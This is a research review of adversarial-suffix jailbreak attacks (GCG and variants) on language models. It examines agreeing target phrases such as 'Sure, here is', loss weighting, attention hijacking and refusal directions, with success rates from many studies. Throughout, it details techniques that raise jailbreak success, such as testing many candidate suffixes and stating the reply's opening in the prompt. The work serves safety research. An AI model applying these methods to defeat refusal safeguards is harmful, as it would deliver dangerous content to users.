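Zou and colleagues say they found the request-repeating target best, but they report no experiment comparing it with a shorter one. The methods in the table search in different ways for the same target. Another of their tests has a condition called "Sure, here's", but it involves no search. The researchers only added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to start its reply with those words. This raised the success rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4, which shows only that asking for the phrase is a weak attack. The joke example explains why "Sure" might fail as a target, and the word "found" suggests that the researchers tried it, but they don't report how often it failed or on which models.

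Comparing results from different papers can't isolate the effect of the target. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list five published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B, all on requests from the same benchmark, and they range from 23.7% to 88%. If one paper used "Sure" as the target and another used the full restatement, a difference of 30 or 40 percentage points between their results could easily come from something else.

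Later experiments have compared targets, but with other differences too. Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded with "Sure" alone as the target, but their hand-written prompt already told the model to restate the request. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a loss on the first few tokens with a loss on the whole target, using prompts that already gave the model the full opening to write. In both cases, the prompt did part of what a request-repeating target is meant to do.

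Dotsinski and Eustratiadis accidentally ran one of their universal attacks with the wrong set of targets, which still restated the request but left out "Sure" and changed the punctuation. They expected this to weaken the attack, but it did much better on Gemma-7B and Qwen3-8B, and about the same on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B it succeeded on 57% of requests, while the usual target had succeeded on only one out of 100. They attributed much of that gap to a failed search with the usual target, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

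Both of their targets named the request, so the accident doesn't show whether naming it matters. It does show that an attack can work without "Sure", and that small changes in wording can have large effects. A direct test would have to run the same search on the same models and requests, with and without the restatement, in several wordings. It would also have to count off-topic replies separately from refusals, because the longer target is supposed to reduce off-topic replies.

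## What does a suffix do to the request inside the model?

If a suffix can make a model drop the request, the model's internal calculations might show signs of it. Several studies have examined these calculations during suffix attacks, and they mostly find that the suffix sharply reduces the request's influence just before the reply starts. In many of these attacks the model still answered the request, so reduced influence doesn't necessarily mean that the model has dropped it.

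A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, and updates the list layer by layer. At each layer, a step called attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from only itself and the tokens before it. A suffix therefore can't change the activations of the request before it, only what later tokens take from the request. The formatting tokens between the suffix and the reply matter most, because the model predicts the first word of the reply from the last of them.

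A suffix could prevent a refusal in two ways. It might hide the request's harmfulness, so the model still registers the question about baking bread but no longer treats it as something to refuse. Or it might displace the request, so later tokens receive little information from the bread question and the model responds to something else. Only displacement leads to override. Both make refusal less likely, so a weaker refusal signal doesn't show which one happened.

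### Cutting off the suffix

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected about 1,200 suffixes from GCG searches on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. The targets were specific to each request, as in Zou and colleagues' attack. The researchers tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests and sampled 1,000 successful attacks. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens in every layer, without changing the text of the prompt, nearly all of these attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, such as the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

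The block also stops the suffix from making the model say "Sure", which might be enough to explain the failures. But when Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with the reply forced to begin with "Sure", nearly all the attacks still failed. They then supplied a longer agreeing opening, using one that restated the request if the dataset included it and "Sure, here's" otherwise. This weakened the effect, but for most suffixes the block still made more than 60% of the attacks fail. The suffix must therefore do more than supply the first word, although a longer opening seems to partly substitute for the suffix.

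They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. They copied what the formatting tokens received through attention in the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying this information for the first few tokens of the reply helped only a little more.

These experiments locate the suffix's effect quite precisely, but they provide little evidence about override. An automatic classifier had already graded the 1,000 replies as good harmful answers, so a suffix that made the model tell a joke would not have been in the sample.

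### How strongly the suffix dominates

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last formatting token. At each layer, attention adds a total vector Y to that token's activation. Y is the sum of the contributions from all the tokens the model has read so far. If the suffix's tokens together contribute the vector C, the suffix's dominance score is

D = (C · Y) / (Y · Y)

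The score counts only the part of C that points in the same direction as Y, and the scores of all the contributions add up to 1. As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose Y is (10, 0), the suffix contributes (9, 3), the request contributes (0.5, −2) and the remaining tokens contribute (0.5, −1). The suffix then scores 0.9, and the request and the remaining tokens score 0.05 each.

With a GCG suffix, the scores in some layers were nearly this lopsided. For one request, the request's influence began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after about layer 15. A suffix of exclamation marks had no such effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the scores over the upper half of the layers for 30 harmful requests. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as any other kind of suffix they tried, including random words, irrelevant facts, and human-written instructions about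 style or to begin with "Sure". In successful attacks, the request's contribution was heavily suppressed.

The score doesn't show that the model had lost the request. The suffix comes after the request, so its tokens can take in information about bread and pass it on, and the score counts all of that as the suffix's contribution. The reply's tokens can also attend to the request directly. Ben-Tov and colleagues took their measurement several tokens before the model writes "bake bread".

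Their results across requests also suggest that the model keeps the request. The suffixes that dominated most tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 on Gemma2-2B and 0.62 on a small Qwen model. When they changed the search to reward suffixes for drawing attention, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. If high dominance usually meant that the model had lost the request, we would expect these suffixes to get fewer answers.

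The study separates failed attacks that began with agreement from other failed attacks. Override would appear in the first group, which would include a reply of "Sure" followed by a joke. However, the example given is a reply that agrees to help and then says "I cannot", which withdraws the agreement but doesn't change the subject. None of the comparison suffixes asked for a different task either, so the dominance score of "Never mind, tell me a joke" is unknown. Scoring that sentence and sorting the failed replies by topic would make the measure much more informative about override.

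### Hidden harmfulness or a displaced request?

In an earlier study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked at a model's internal signal for refusal. They subtracted the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. In 13 chat models, removing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

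"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. It tested 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last formatting token, the refusal direction was strong with no suffix and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it was about as weak as for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request, but their attention shifted to the suffix when the adversarial one was added.

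Both hypotheses predict this result. If the suffix hides the harmfulness of the bread question, the refusal signal should disappear. It should also disappear if the suffix replaces the question with a request for a joke, because a joke is harmless. In that case the heads should attend to the suffix because it contains the new request. Arditi and colleagues chose the suffix because it bypassed refusal, but an off-topic reply would also count as bypassing refusal. They acknowledge that one model and one suffix can't give a full account of how such attacks work, and that their "refusal direction" might instead represent something like harm or danger.

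Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last formatting token cluster by whether the model will refuse. To test the difference, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm. In an example from their conference slides, the request is to make a cake, so the correct answer is "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No".

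With some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low while the harmfulness signal stayed high, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This may help explain a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues mention. They found that a suffix strongly suppresses the refusal direction, whereas *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 study, had found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be true if the suffix mainly affects refusal.

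The balance between the two signals also depends on the attack. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks that don't use optimised suffixes. Asking the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Rewording the request did the reverse, and hiding it in computer code suppressed both. Once the model was writing a harmful answer, the harmfulness signal returned, although more weakly for the code attack. *HARC* left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, so evidence on how suffixes affect the two signals is still limited. Measuring the signals during the reply, as *HARC* did, could help researchers study override, since the harmfulness signal should return if the model is answering a harmful request but not if it is telling a joke.

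*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) examined suffixes produced with a faster version of GCG. It built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception, and measured how a suffix moved the activation at the last formatting token along them. Among the largest shifts were those towards generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. This is some evidence against displacement, because there is no obvious reason for the activation to shift towards harmful content when the model is about to tell a joke. The result is also compatible with a weak refusal signal, since a model can be about to produce something harmful without being about to refuse.

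The evidence is indirect. Scherbakov and colleagues highlight the largest of many shifts, and they warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a related one. Pushing activations against the shifted directions made the attacks less successful. On Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 when they pushed in random directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The directions evidently matter to the attack, but the results don't establish that each one represents the concept in its label.

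### Attention to the request and the position of the suffix

The shift in attention that Arditi and colleagues saw with one suffix also appears in larger tests. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against four models. For each attention head, they measured the attention on the request as the model produced the first token of its reply, then divided the value with the suffix by the value without one. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to 0.3 at the end. Attention weights add up to 1, so any added text takes some attention away from the request, which probably explains the initial 0.8. The later fall can't be due to length, because the suffix had 60 tokens throughout.

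Hu and colleagues think attention can also shift too far toward the suffix. Their defence concentrates attention on fewer tokens, and they suggest that if attention settles on the suffix, the model may no longer produce an on-topic harmful answer, so the attack fails. This is close to override, but they offer it as an intuition and don't test it by counting off-topic replies. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw off-topic replies from Gemma-7B with 60-token suffixes, so a count would be especially interesting at that length.

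An attack can also succeed while attention stays on the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to search for strings placed either before or after the request. They measured attention from the tokens of the target, a slightly later position in the text than Hu and colleagues used. In successful attacks on Llama-2, the later layers attended more to the string when it came after the request, but most layers attended mainly to the request when the string came first. They report the same trend in other models.

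Neither position was always better for the attacker. These are the success rates on 100 requests, with each string tested in the position for which it was optimised:

| Model | String before the request | String after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

An attack can therefore succeed without drawing attention away from the request. Part of the difference may come from the order of the text. A string at the front can change the request's activations, which a suffix can't do, but its own activations can't depend on the request. Position might also affect override, because a string at the front would have to instruct the model to disregard a question that comes later. Eddoubi and colleagues don't report whether off-topic replies were rarer with the string at the front.

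### The first token as a proxy for refusal

To save computation, researchers who study refusal often look only at the first token of the reply. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) examines how well this works. The method takes a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then searches for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that restore the refusal. The search is designed to bring the first-token probabilities closer to those for the refused request, and it counts the refusal as restored when the most likely first token is the same.

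This can't work if the refusal and the harmful answer begin with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja found this in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). In one case, the model's refusal of the original request began with "I". The jailbreak asked for several pieces of writing, with the first headed "I. Sonnet", so the harmful reply also began with "I". In another case, the model opened its reply to the jailbreak with a refusal, then answered anyway under a second heading.

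They argue that the proxy is still justified because such cases are rare and mostly come from a few types of jailbreak, so researchers can largely predict where it will fail. They also used an automatic judge to check complete replies for 50 Llama examples. Their method still prevented more harmful answers than two earlier methods in every layer they tested. This supports the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show that the first token correctly indicates whether each reply is harmful.

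How reliably a first token signals refusal can also depend on the question. In the cake test, Zhao and colleagues counted "No" as a refusal token. A reader of their forum post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question about harm isn't the same as refusing to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words associated with refusal.

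The 5.5% and 10.0% figures don't measure how often "Sure" would fail as an attack target. Kumar and Ahuja included only jailbreaks that had succeeded, and most were not GCG suffixes. They counted pairs in which the first word stayed the same although the model had gone from refusing to answering. With override, the first word changes, so a first-token check would correctly show that the model hadn't opened with a refusal but wouldn't detect the change of subject.

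## How much of the target has to be optimised?

One of the most successful attacks of 2024, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, searched for suffixes that made "Sure" more likely as the first token of the reply and scored nothing after it. It therefore did not use a request-repeating target, which is meant to stop the search from dropping the request. On 50 harmful requests, they reported a 100% success rate against Llama-2-Chat in three sizes, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and GPT-4o, among other models of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. This suggests that a first-token target does not always lead to override, where the model produces something else, such as a joke, instead of answering the request.

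### One optimised word in a long prompt

The hand-written prompt already gave the model the full opening, including a restatement of the request, and told it not to change the subject, so the search only had to get the model to begin that opening.

The bread example shows why this can be enough. Suppose that, with such a prompt, the probability of ", here is how to bake bread" after "Sure" is 0.9 whichever suffix is used. The loss on the full target is then always the loss on "Sure" plus 0.11, so both targets rank the suffixes in the same order. This holds only if the suffix doesn't undo the prompt's instructions, as may have happened with the very long suffixes on Gemma-7B.

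The success rates with and without the search show how much the prompt and the suffix each contributed to the attack's success. In the last column, the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and search | Prompt and search from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
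| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

On the Llama models, the prompt did not work until a search optimised the suffix to produce the first word, "Sure". But the results don't include a search without the prompt, so they don't show that "Sure" is a sufficient target on its own. Reusing suffixes probably worked so well because a suffix that only has to produce "Sure", while the prompt supplies the subject, contains little that is specific to one request.

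On other models the prompt mattered more than the search. On GPT-4o, the usual prompt failed completely and adding a search barely helped, but a different prompt succeeded on 72% of requests by itself and 100% with a search. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the usual prompt succeeded on 8% of requests by itself and 12% with a search. A prompt containing an example of a harmful answer reached 90%, and 100% with a search. For that prompt, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the target from "Sure" to "Step" to match the way the example began. They also tried "certainly" and "exactly" in place of "Sure" and saw no improvement. The exact word seems to matter less than whether it leads into the reply that the prompt describes.

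The 100% figures also depend on the judge. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that a reply with a perfect score from GPT-4 isn't always useful to an attacker, and they found several false positives on Claude 2.1. Success rates were nearly the same with three other judges in almost all cases, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Stating the target and scoring it

Separating the effects of the prompt and the loss requires an experiment that varies each of them. Yang and colleagues come closest to this. They argue that GCG's usual target imposes two unnecessary constraints. It requires an opening that the model might not use even when it complies, and it penalises harmless differences later on, such as "here is how to bake sourdough bread" instead of "here is how to bake bread". They removed the first constraint by stating the wanted opening in the prompt, and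 the second by scoring only the first two tokens of the target.

They tested the changes separately and together. In each condition they used 20 requests to search for one string, tried it on a standard set of 200, and had an automatic classifier judge the replies. They did this three times. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the success rate, in per cent, across the three runs.

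| Model and prompt | Whole target scored | First two tokens scored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, opening not stated | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 25.8 ± 19.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, opening stated | 51.0 ± 25.3 | 85.2 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, opening not stated | 50.8 ± 14.7 | 20.7 ± 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, opening stated | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 77.8 ± 1.5 |

When the prompt didn't state the opening, shortening the scored part of the target never helped. On Llama-2, results dropped by 30 percentage points, which is large even given the spread between runs. On Llama-3, the drop of about 6 points could easily be chance. When the prompt did state the opening, scoring only two tokens did much better on Llama-3 and slightly worse on Llama-2. A short target therefore seems to need a prompt that supplies the rest of it, as in the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

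The Llama-2 result is what override would produce, since the first two tokens of an agreeing opening contain nothing about the request. It doesn't prove override, because the published rates don't separate off-topic replies from refusals, and a model can write "Sure" and refuse in the same sentence. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) includes a case in which Llama-2 answered a harmful request with "Sure, I can't satisfy your request", which fully meets a first-token target without changing the subject.

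The first three Llama-3 averages are very uncertain. A standard deviation of 27.6 over three runs means the best and worst runs were at least 47 points apart, so the same search sometimes worked well and sometimes hardly at all. With the opening stated and only two tokens scored, all three runs were within a point of each other, and this consistency may matter as much as the higher average.

The paper's text also doesn't match its table. In the text, success on Llama-3 falls from 85.2% to 71.8% as the search scores more of the target, from two tokens up to all of them, with the opening stated throughout. The 71.8% should therefore be for the same condition as the table's 51.0%, but Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The figures for this condition also differ when the same strings are tried on Llama-2 (2.5% in the text and 4.7% in the table), so the numbers may come from different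 sets of runs. With a standard deviation of 25.3, an average of 71.8% would not be surprising. Scoring only two tokens gained 13 or 34 points on Llama-3, depending on which figure is right.

When Yang and colleagues tried the strings on seven other models, stating the opening in the prompt raised the success rate more than shortening the loss did. For strings found on Llama-3, the average success rate rose from 18.4% to 44.8% when the prompt stated the opening, and to 50.3% when the search also scored only two tokens. For strings found on Llama-2, the rates were 20.5%, 49.3% and 49.9%. Some of this gain may have come from the prompt alone, because the experiment did not test stating the opening without a search. Zou and colleagues found that just asking for "Sure, here's" helped only a little on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it might help more on weaker models.

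Measurements of the loss suggest that stating the opening in the prompt helps because the search no longer has to force a phrase that the model would not otherwise use. When Llama-3 answered harmless requests, the loss on the first ten tokens of its own replies was between 0.04 and 0.24. The loss on GCG's target stayed well above this range even after the attack had begun to work, so the model was complying in words other than the target's. Once the prompt stated the opening, the loss on the target mostly fell within the range.

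Scoring two tokens was enough only when the searched string came before the request. When the string came after, as in a normal suffix attack, scoring two tokens didn't also optimise the rest of the target. Yang and colleagues therefore put the string first in their full method, while standard GCG puts it last. They report that position made little difference when the search scored the whole target, but their 85.2% result is for a string placed before the request.

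### When the later tokens outweigh the first

Scoring a long target has its own danger, because many small improvements in the later tokens can outweigh a bad first token. Take the target "Sure, here is how to bake bread in a home oven", which has twelve tokens if the comma counts as one. Suppose the search compares two suffixes, E and F, with these invented probabilities:

| | Suffix E | Suffix F |
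|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Probability of each later token | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Average loss per token | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Total loss | 3.56 | 4.43 |
| Probability of the whole target | 0.028 | 0.012 |

The search selects E, even though with E the model starts with something other than "Sure", most likely a refusal, 19 times in 20. The average of 0.30 does not show this, and E also has the lower total loss.

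If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, E is more likely than F to produce all twelve target tokens, as its lower loss indicates. But the attacker doesn't need those exact twelve. With F the model might write "Sure, here's how to make a simple loaf", which the loss penalises even though it is just as good for the user. If the model gives a recipe 80% of the time after "Sure" with either suffix, then 4% of replies with E and 48% of replies with F begin with "Sure" and give a recipe.

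The difference is greater if the system always picks the most probable token. With F, every target token has a probability above one half, so the model writes the whole target every time. With E, if a refusal word has most of the remaining 0.95 probability, the model refuses every time and never reaches the eleven tokens that gave E its low loss.

Liao and Sun generated replies by picking the most probable token at each step. For the low-loss suffixes that failed on Llama-2, only the first target token ranked badly. They connect this to exposure bias, the mismatch between teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the target's preceding tokens, and generation, where it continues from its own output.

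*Don't Say No* reports a matching result for suffixes sampled throughout a GCG search. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one in the final batch had the lowest loss, and the final-batch result held under two judges. The paper attributes this to a high loss on the first tokens. However, the experiment compares only each suffix's overall loss with its success rate, so it shows that the loss ranks suffixes badly but not that the first token is the reason. Liao and Sun's token-by-token measurements are more direct evidence for that explanation.

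### Giving the first token more weight

If the first token decides whether the model refuses, it makes sense to give it more weight. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) tested how often refusals begin with the first token by giving 520 harmful requests, without any suffix, to three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Depending on the model, the most probable first token was on a predefined list of refusal tokens for 92.1% to 98.8% of requests. For models like these, a suffix that doesn't change the first token will rarely get an answer.

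The extra weight the first token needs depends on the suffixes. In the twelve-token example, E is worse than F by about 2.5 on the first token and better by about 3.4 on the other eleven combined. The search would switch to F only if the first token had more than about 1.35 times the weight of each other token.

*Don't Say No* uses weights that decline gradually along the target, from about 1 for the first token to 0.5 for the last. With these weights, the token losses in this example give E a score of 3.42 and F a score of 3.56. The gap is much smaller, but the search would still choose E. As the formula is printed, the weights would have no effect on the search, because it multiplies each token's probability by its weight before taking the logarithm. The logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the weights only add the same constant to every suffix's loss. Presumably the program applies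 the weights to the log-probabilities instead.

The reported benefits of giving early tokens more weight are mixed. With its own loss, *Don't Say No* found that the lowest-loss suffix in the final batch was also the most successful. But that loss also penalises refusal phrases, so the improvement may not come from the weights. In another test, the paper reports that every version, including one without the refusal term, did better than GCG. Liao and Sun also tried giving the first few tokens more weight and found that the failures persisted. They don't report the weights, so the change may have been too small, or weighting may not be enough when the first token is hard to optimise.

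Fixed weights also bring back some of the original problem. As the first token's weight increases, the loss gets closer to that of a first-token target, and "bake bread" does less to prevent override. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) avoids choosing the important positions in advance. Its loss uses a softmax, which turns the token losses into positive weights that add up to 1, to give the most weight to whichever tokens currently have the highest loss. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour those tokens.

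At a temperature of 1, each token's weight is proportional to one divided by its probability. In the example, "Sure" gets 63% of the total weight with E but only 10% with F. The weighted loss is 1.92 for E and 0.37 for F, so the search now chooses F. In principle, the method should also penalise a joke suffix, because if the model readily writes "Sure" but is unlikely to continue with "here is how to bake bread", the weight moves to the unlikely words. But the tokens that received the most weight in the paper mostly concerned the format of the reply, such as "sure" and "step", and didn't depend on the question. The method may therefore do more against refusal than against override.

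Nurlanov and colleagues used a stricter rule in an attack that, like the search for "Sure", needs no gradients. Their loss tests whether the model would write the target if it always picked its most probable token. It gives every token after the first mismatch the same large penalty, however probable that token would have been under teacher forcing. E would therefore get no credit for its eleven good tokens, and F would score much better. The full attack combines this loss with the ordinary one.

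### Testing more than the lowest-loss suffix

The stricter loss mattered much less than how Nurlanov and colleagues chose the final suffix. They compared versions of their attack on Llama-2, giving each version and GCG the same amount of computation.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% ± 5 |
| Basic search, lowest-loss suffix | 42% ± 4 |
| Several candidates tested, ordinary loss | 77% ± 1 |
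| Several candidates tested, stricter loss added | 80% ± 2 |

Testing several candidates raised the success rate by 35 points, and the stricter loss added another three, which is close to the variation between runs. No result is reported for the stricter loss without candidate testing. It could help more there, because testing many suffixes can make up for a loss that sometimes ranks them badly.

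Half of the tested candidates had the lowest losses of the whole search, and the other half came from different points in the search. Choosing by loss alone tended to give nearly identical suffixes that failed together. A classifier then checked the model's actual replies to the candidates, and the final attack could use several of the suffixes that passed. With only one final attempt, the success rate was still 78%, but this figure doesn't count the failed attempts during the check.

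Liao and Sun had already found a gain of this size on Llama-2. When they tested every candidate from each individual search, success rose from 20% to 77%. For universal suffixes, they kept only the best suffix from each step, and success on the same 30 requests rose from 23% to 83%. On their harder set of 100 requests, success rose from 1% to 16% for individual searches and from 39% to 94% for universal suffixes.

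More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The 94% came from trying 257 universal suffixes on each request. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of failed replies, independently each time, an attack that never worked would still appear to succeed on about 92% of requests. False positives can't account for most of the result, because about 30 of the 257 suffixes worked on the average request that the attack broke, and such a judge would wrongly accept only two or three. Liao and Sun also required two automatic checks to agree. But a success rate based on the best of hundreds of attempts isn't comparable with one based on a single suffix.

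Trying several suffixes also helped when the search targeted only the first token of the reply. Li and Liu searched for suffixes that closed the gap between the model's strongest refusal token and its strongest agreeing token at that position. They then appended "Here's" to each suffix. They counted a reply as a success only if it complied and stayed on the topic of the request, so override would count as a failure.

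On nine of 13 models, a single suffix from one version of their search did worse than adding "Sure, here's" to the request, while a single suffix from another version did better on eight. When they counted a request as broken if any of eight suffixes worked, success ranged from 37.9% to 95.2%. They found the suffixes on the smallest model in each family and reused them on the larger ones, so some failures may be due to the change of model. The results still suggest that shifting the first token away from refusal is often not enough to get an on-topic answer, and that different suffixes fail on different requests.

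The full target is still in use. *Breadth Beats Depth*, from September 2026, adds up the losses of all the tokens in the opening with equal weight. A search can use that loss to find promising suffixes, as long as a separate check determines which ones worked.

### What is the first token in a diffusion model?

All of this assumes that the model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank and keeps some of the predictions, which can be anywhere in the reply. The "first" token can therefore mean the one in the leading position or one kept at the earliest step, and these may be different tokens.

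LLaDA, an open diffusion model, can fill in the middle of a reply first, but Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found in *Where to Start Alignment?* that it filled in its replies almost from left to right, for harmless and harmful requests alike. They adapted GCG to optimise a suffix for a phrase at a chosen position and tried it on 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 33% of requests when the target was an agreeing phrase at the start of the reply, but on only 2% when it was a phrase such as "The next step is" at the thirtieth token. The suffixes could rarely make the model fill in a chosen phrase in the middle first.

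Researchers can test the two meanings separately by prefilling, which lets them fix a phrase at any position before the first step. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Token Positions* with one agreeing phrase that didn't name the request. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe replies.

| Model | No phrase | Start of reply | One quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
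|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 1.3 | 93.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 1.9 | 74.1 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Both meanings of "first" matter. Wang and colleagues found that a phrase fixed before the first step had a large effect on LLaDA even late in the reply, though the effect was largest at the start. When Xie and colleagues prefilled LLaDA, phrases in the middle did more harm than those at the start. However, they used agreeing phrases at the start and phrases about the next step in the middle, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of wording. Wang and colleagues kept the wording the same, so theirs is the better test of position.

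A diffusion model also doesn't produce the left-to-right probabilities that make the usual loss quick to compute, so an attacker has to estimate the loss by blanking out random tokens and having the model restore them. *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM* (Neyroud and Corley, 2026), a small exploratory study, found that this estimate fluctuated and was a poor guide to success. In one set of ten altered prompts, the only one that worked had the third-highest loss. The study's suffix attacks on the version of LLaDA without instruction training mostly failed, often producing nonsensical, repetitive or unrelated output. Some of those replies no longer addressed the request, probably because the altered prompt confused the model rather than because the search had found an easier task for it.

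## Does a reply that restates the request go on to answer it?

A model can write "Sure, here is how to bake bread" and still not give a recipe, even though naming the request in the target is meant to keep the model on the subject. Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens in work that first appeared in December 2024, with a later version published at NeurIPS 2025. On four open models, GCG with the usual request-repeating target got a satisfactory answer to only 11% to 17% of requests. On one of the four, Gemma-2, nearly all the failures came after the model had agreed.

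### How the attacks failed

Zhu and colleagues picked 50 highly harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Models tend to be lenient about some topics, such as misinformation, and strict about others, so a broader mix would have made the results harder to compare. The researchers ran GCG four times on each request and averaged the results. They had a language model judge the replies and told it to check that each was complete and faithful, which commonly used judges often failed to do. The table shows the results for 20-token suffixes as percentages.

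| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |

The attacks succeeded at similar rates on Llama-2 and Gemma-2 but failed in very different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused, so a stronger search might have helped. Gemma-2 rarely refused, so there was little for a stronger search to improve.

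Leaving out the refusals gives a rough estimate of how often agreeing led to answering: 47% on Llama-2, 32% on Llama-3.1, 24% on Llama-3 and 12% on Gemma-2. The estimate is rough because a reply that isn't a refusal may not begin with the exact target.

Some incomplete replies only restated the request. Another used the restated request as a heading, followed by a disclaimer that the model couldn't provide such a guide. In the unfaithful examples, one model took a verb in the request literally and gave gardening advice, and another set the request inside a video game and wrote about the game. For the bread request, a similar reply might explain how to make bread in Minecraft.

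These two replies are close to override because they repeat the words of the request but change the task. But the unfaithful category also includes replies that stay on the subject and are too unrealistic to use, and Zhu and colleagues don't count the two types separately. The 67.8% on Gemma-2 is therefore closer to an upper limit on override than an estimate of it.

The table also doesn't show whether the search found a suffix that changed the task or the model changed it despite the suffix. Zhu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that newer models have learned to correct themselves after agreeing, perhaps because developers used this opening in safety training.

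### What happens as the loss falls

Zhu and colleagues grouped their attacks by final loss and found that refusals became rarer as the loss fell. But incomplete and unfaithful replies became more common, and the total failure rate stayed above 80%. This suggests that the search was not the main problem, because suffixes with a lower loss should then have gotten more answers. The model wrote the target and then failed to answer. Liao and Sun found a different problem on Llama-2, where the first token was so unlikely that the model never wrote the target.

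It isn't clear whether this pattern holds within each model. If the groups combine all four models, some of the shift could come from the mix in each group, since Gemma-2 rarely refuses and may account for many of the low-loss attacks.

Longer suffixes generally reached a lower loss, but using 40 tokens clearly helped the attacker only on Llama-2, the oldest model, and did little on the other three. On Llama-2, refusals fell by 22.6 percentage points to 49.7%. The success rate rose by 13.1 points, doubling to 26.1%, and unfaithful replies rose by the other 9.5 points. On Llama-3, refusals fell by 8.3 points but success rose by only 3.6. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, refusals didn't fall, and success dropped slightly, to 16.5% and 9.5%.

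### Writing the opening for the model

Prefilling removes the need to search for a prompt that produces the target. Zhu and colleagues started the model's reply with "Sure, here is" and the restated request, then let the model continue. This is equivalent to a loss of zero on the target, so success depends only on what the model writes after it.

Prefilling the target eliminated direct refusals but did not succeed significantly more often than GCG, because many replies were still incomplete or unfaithful. Even a perfect search for this target would therefore have failed often, so much of the problem is the target itself rather than the search.

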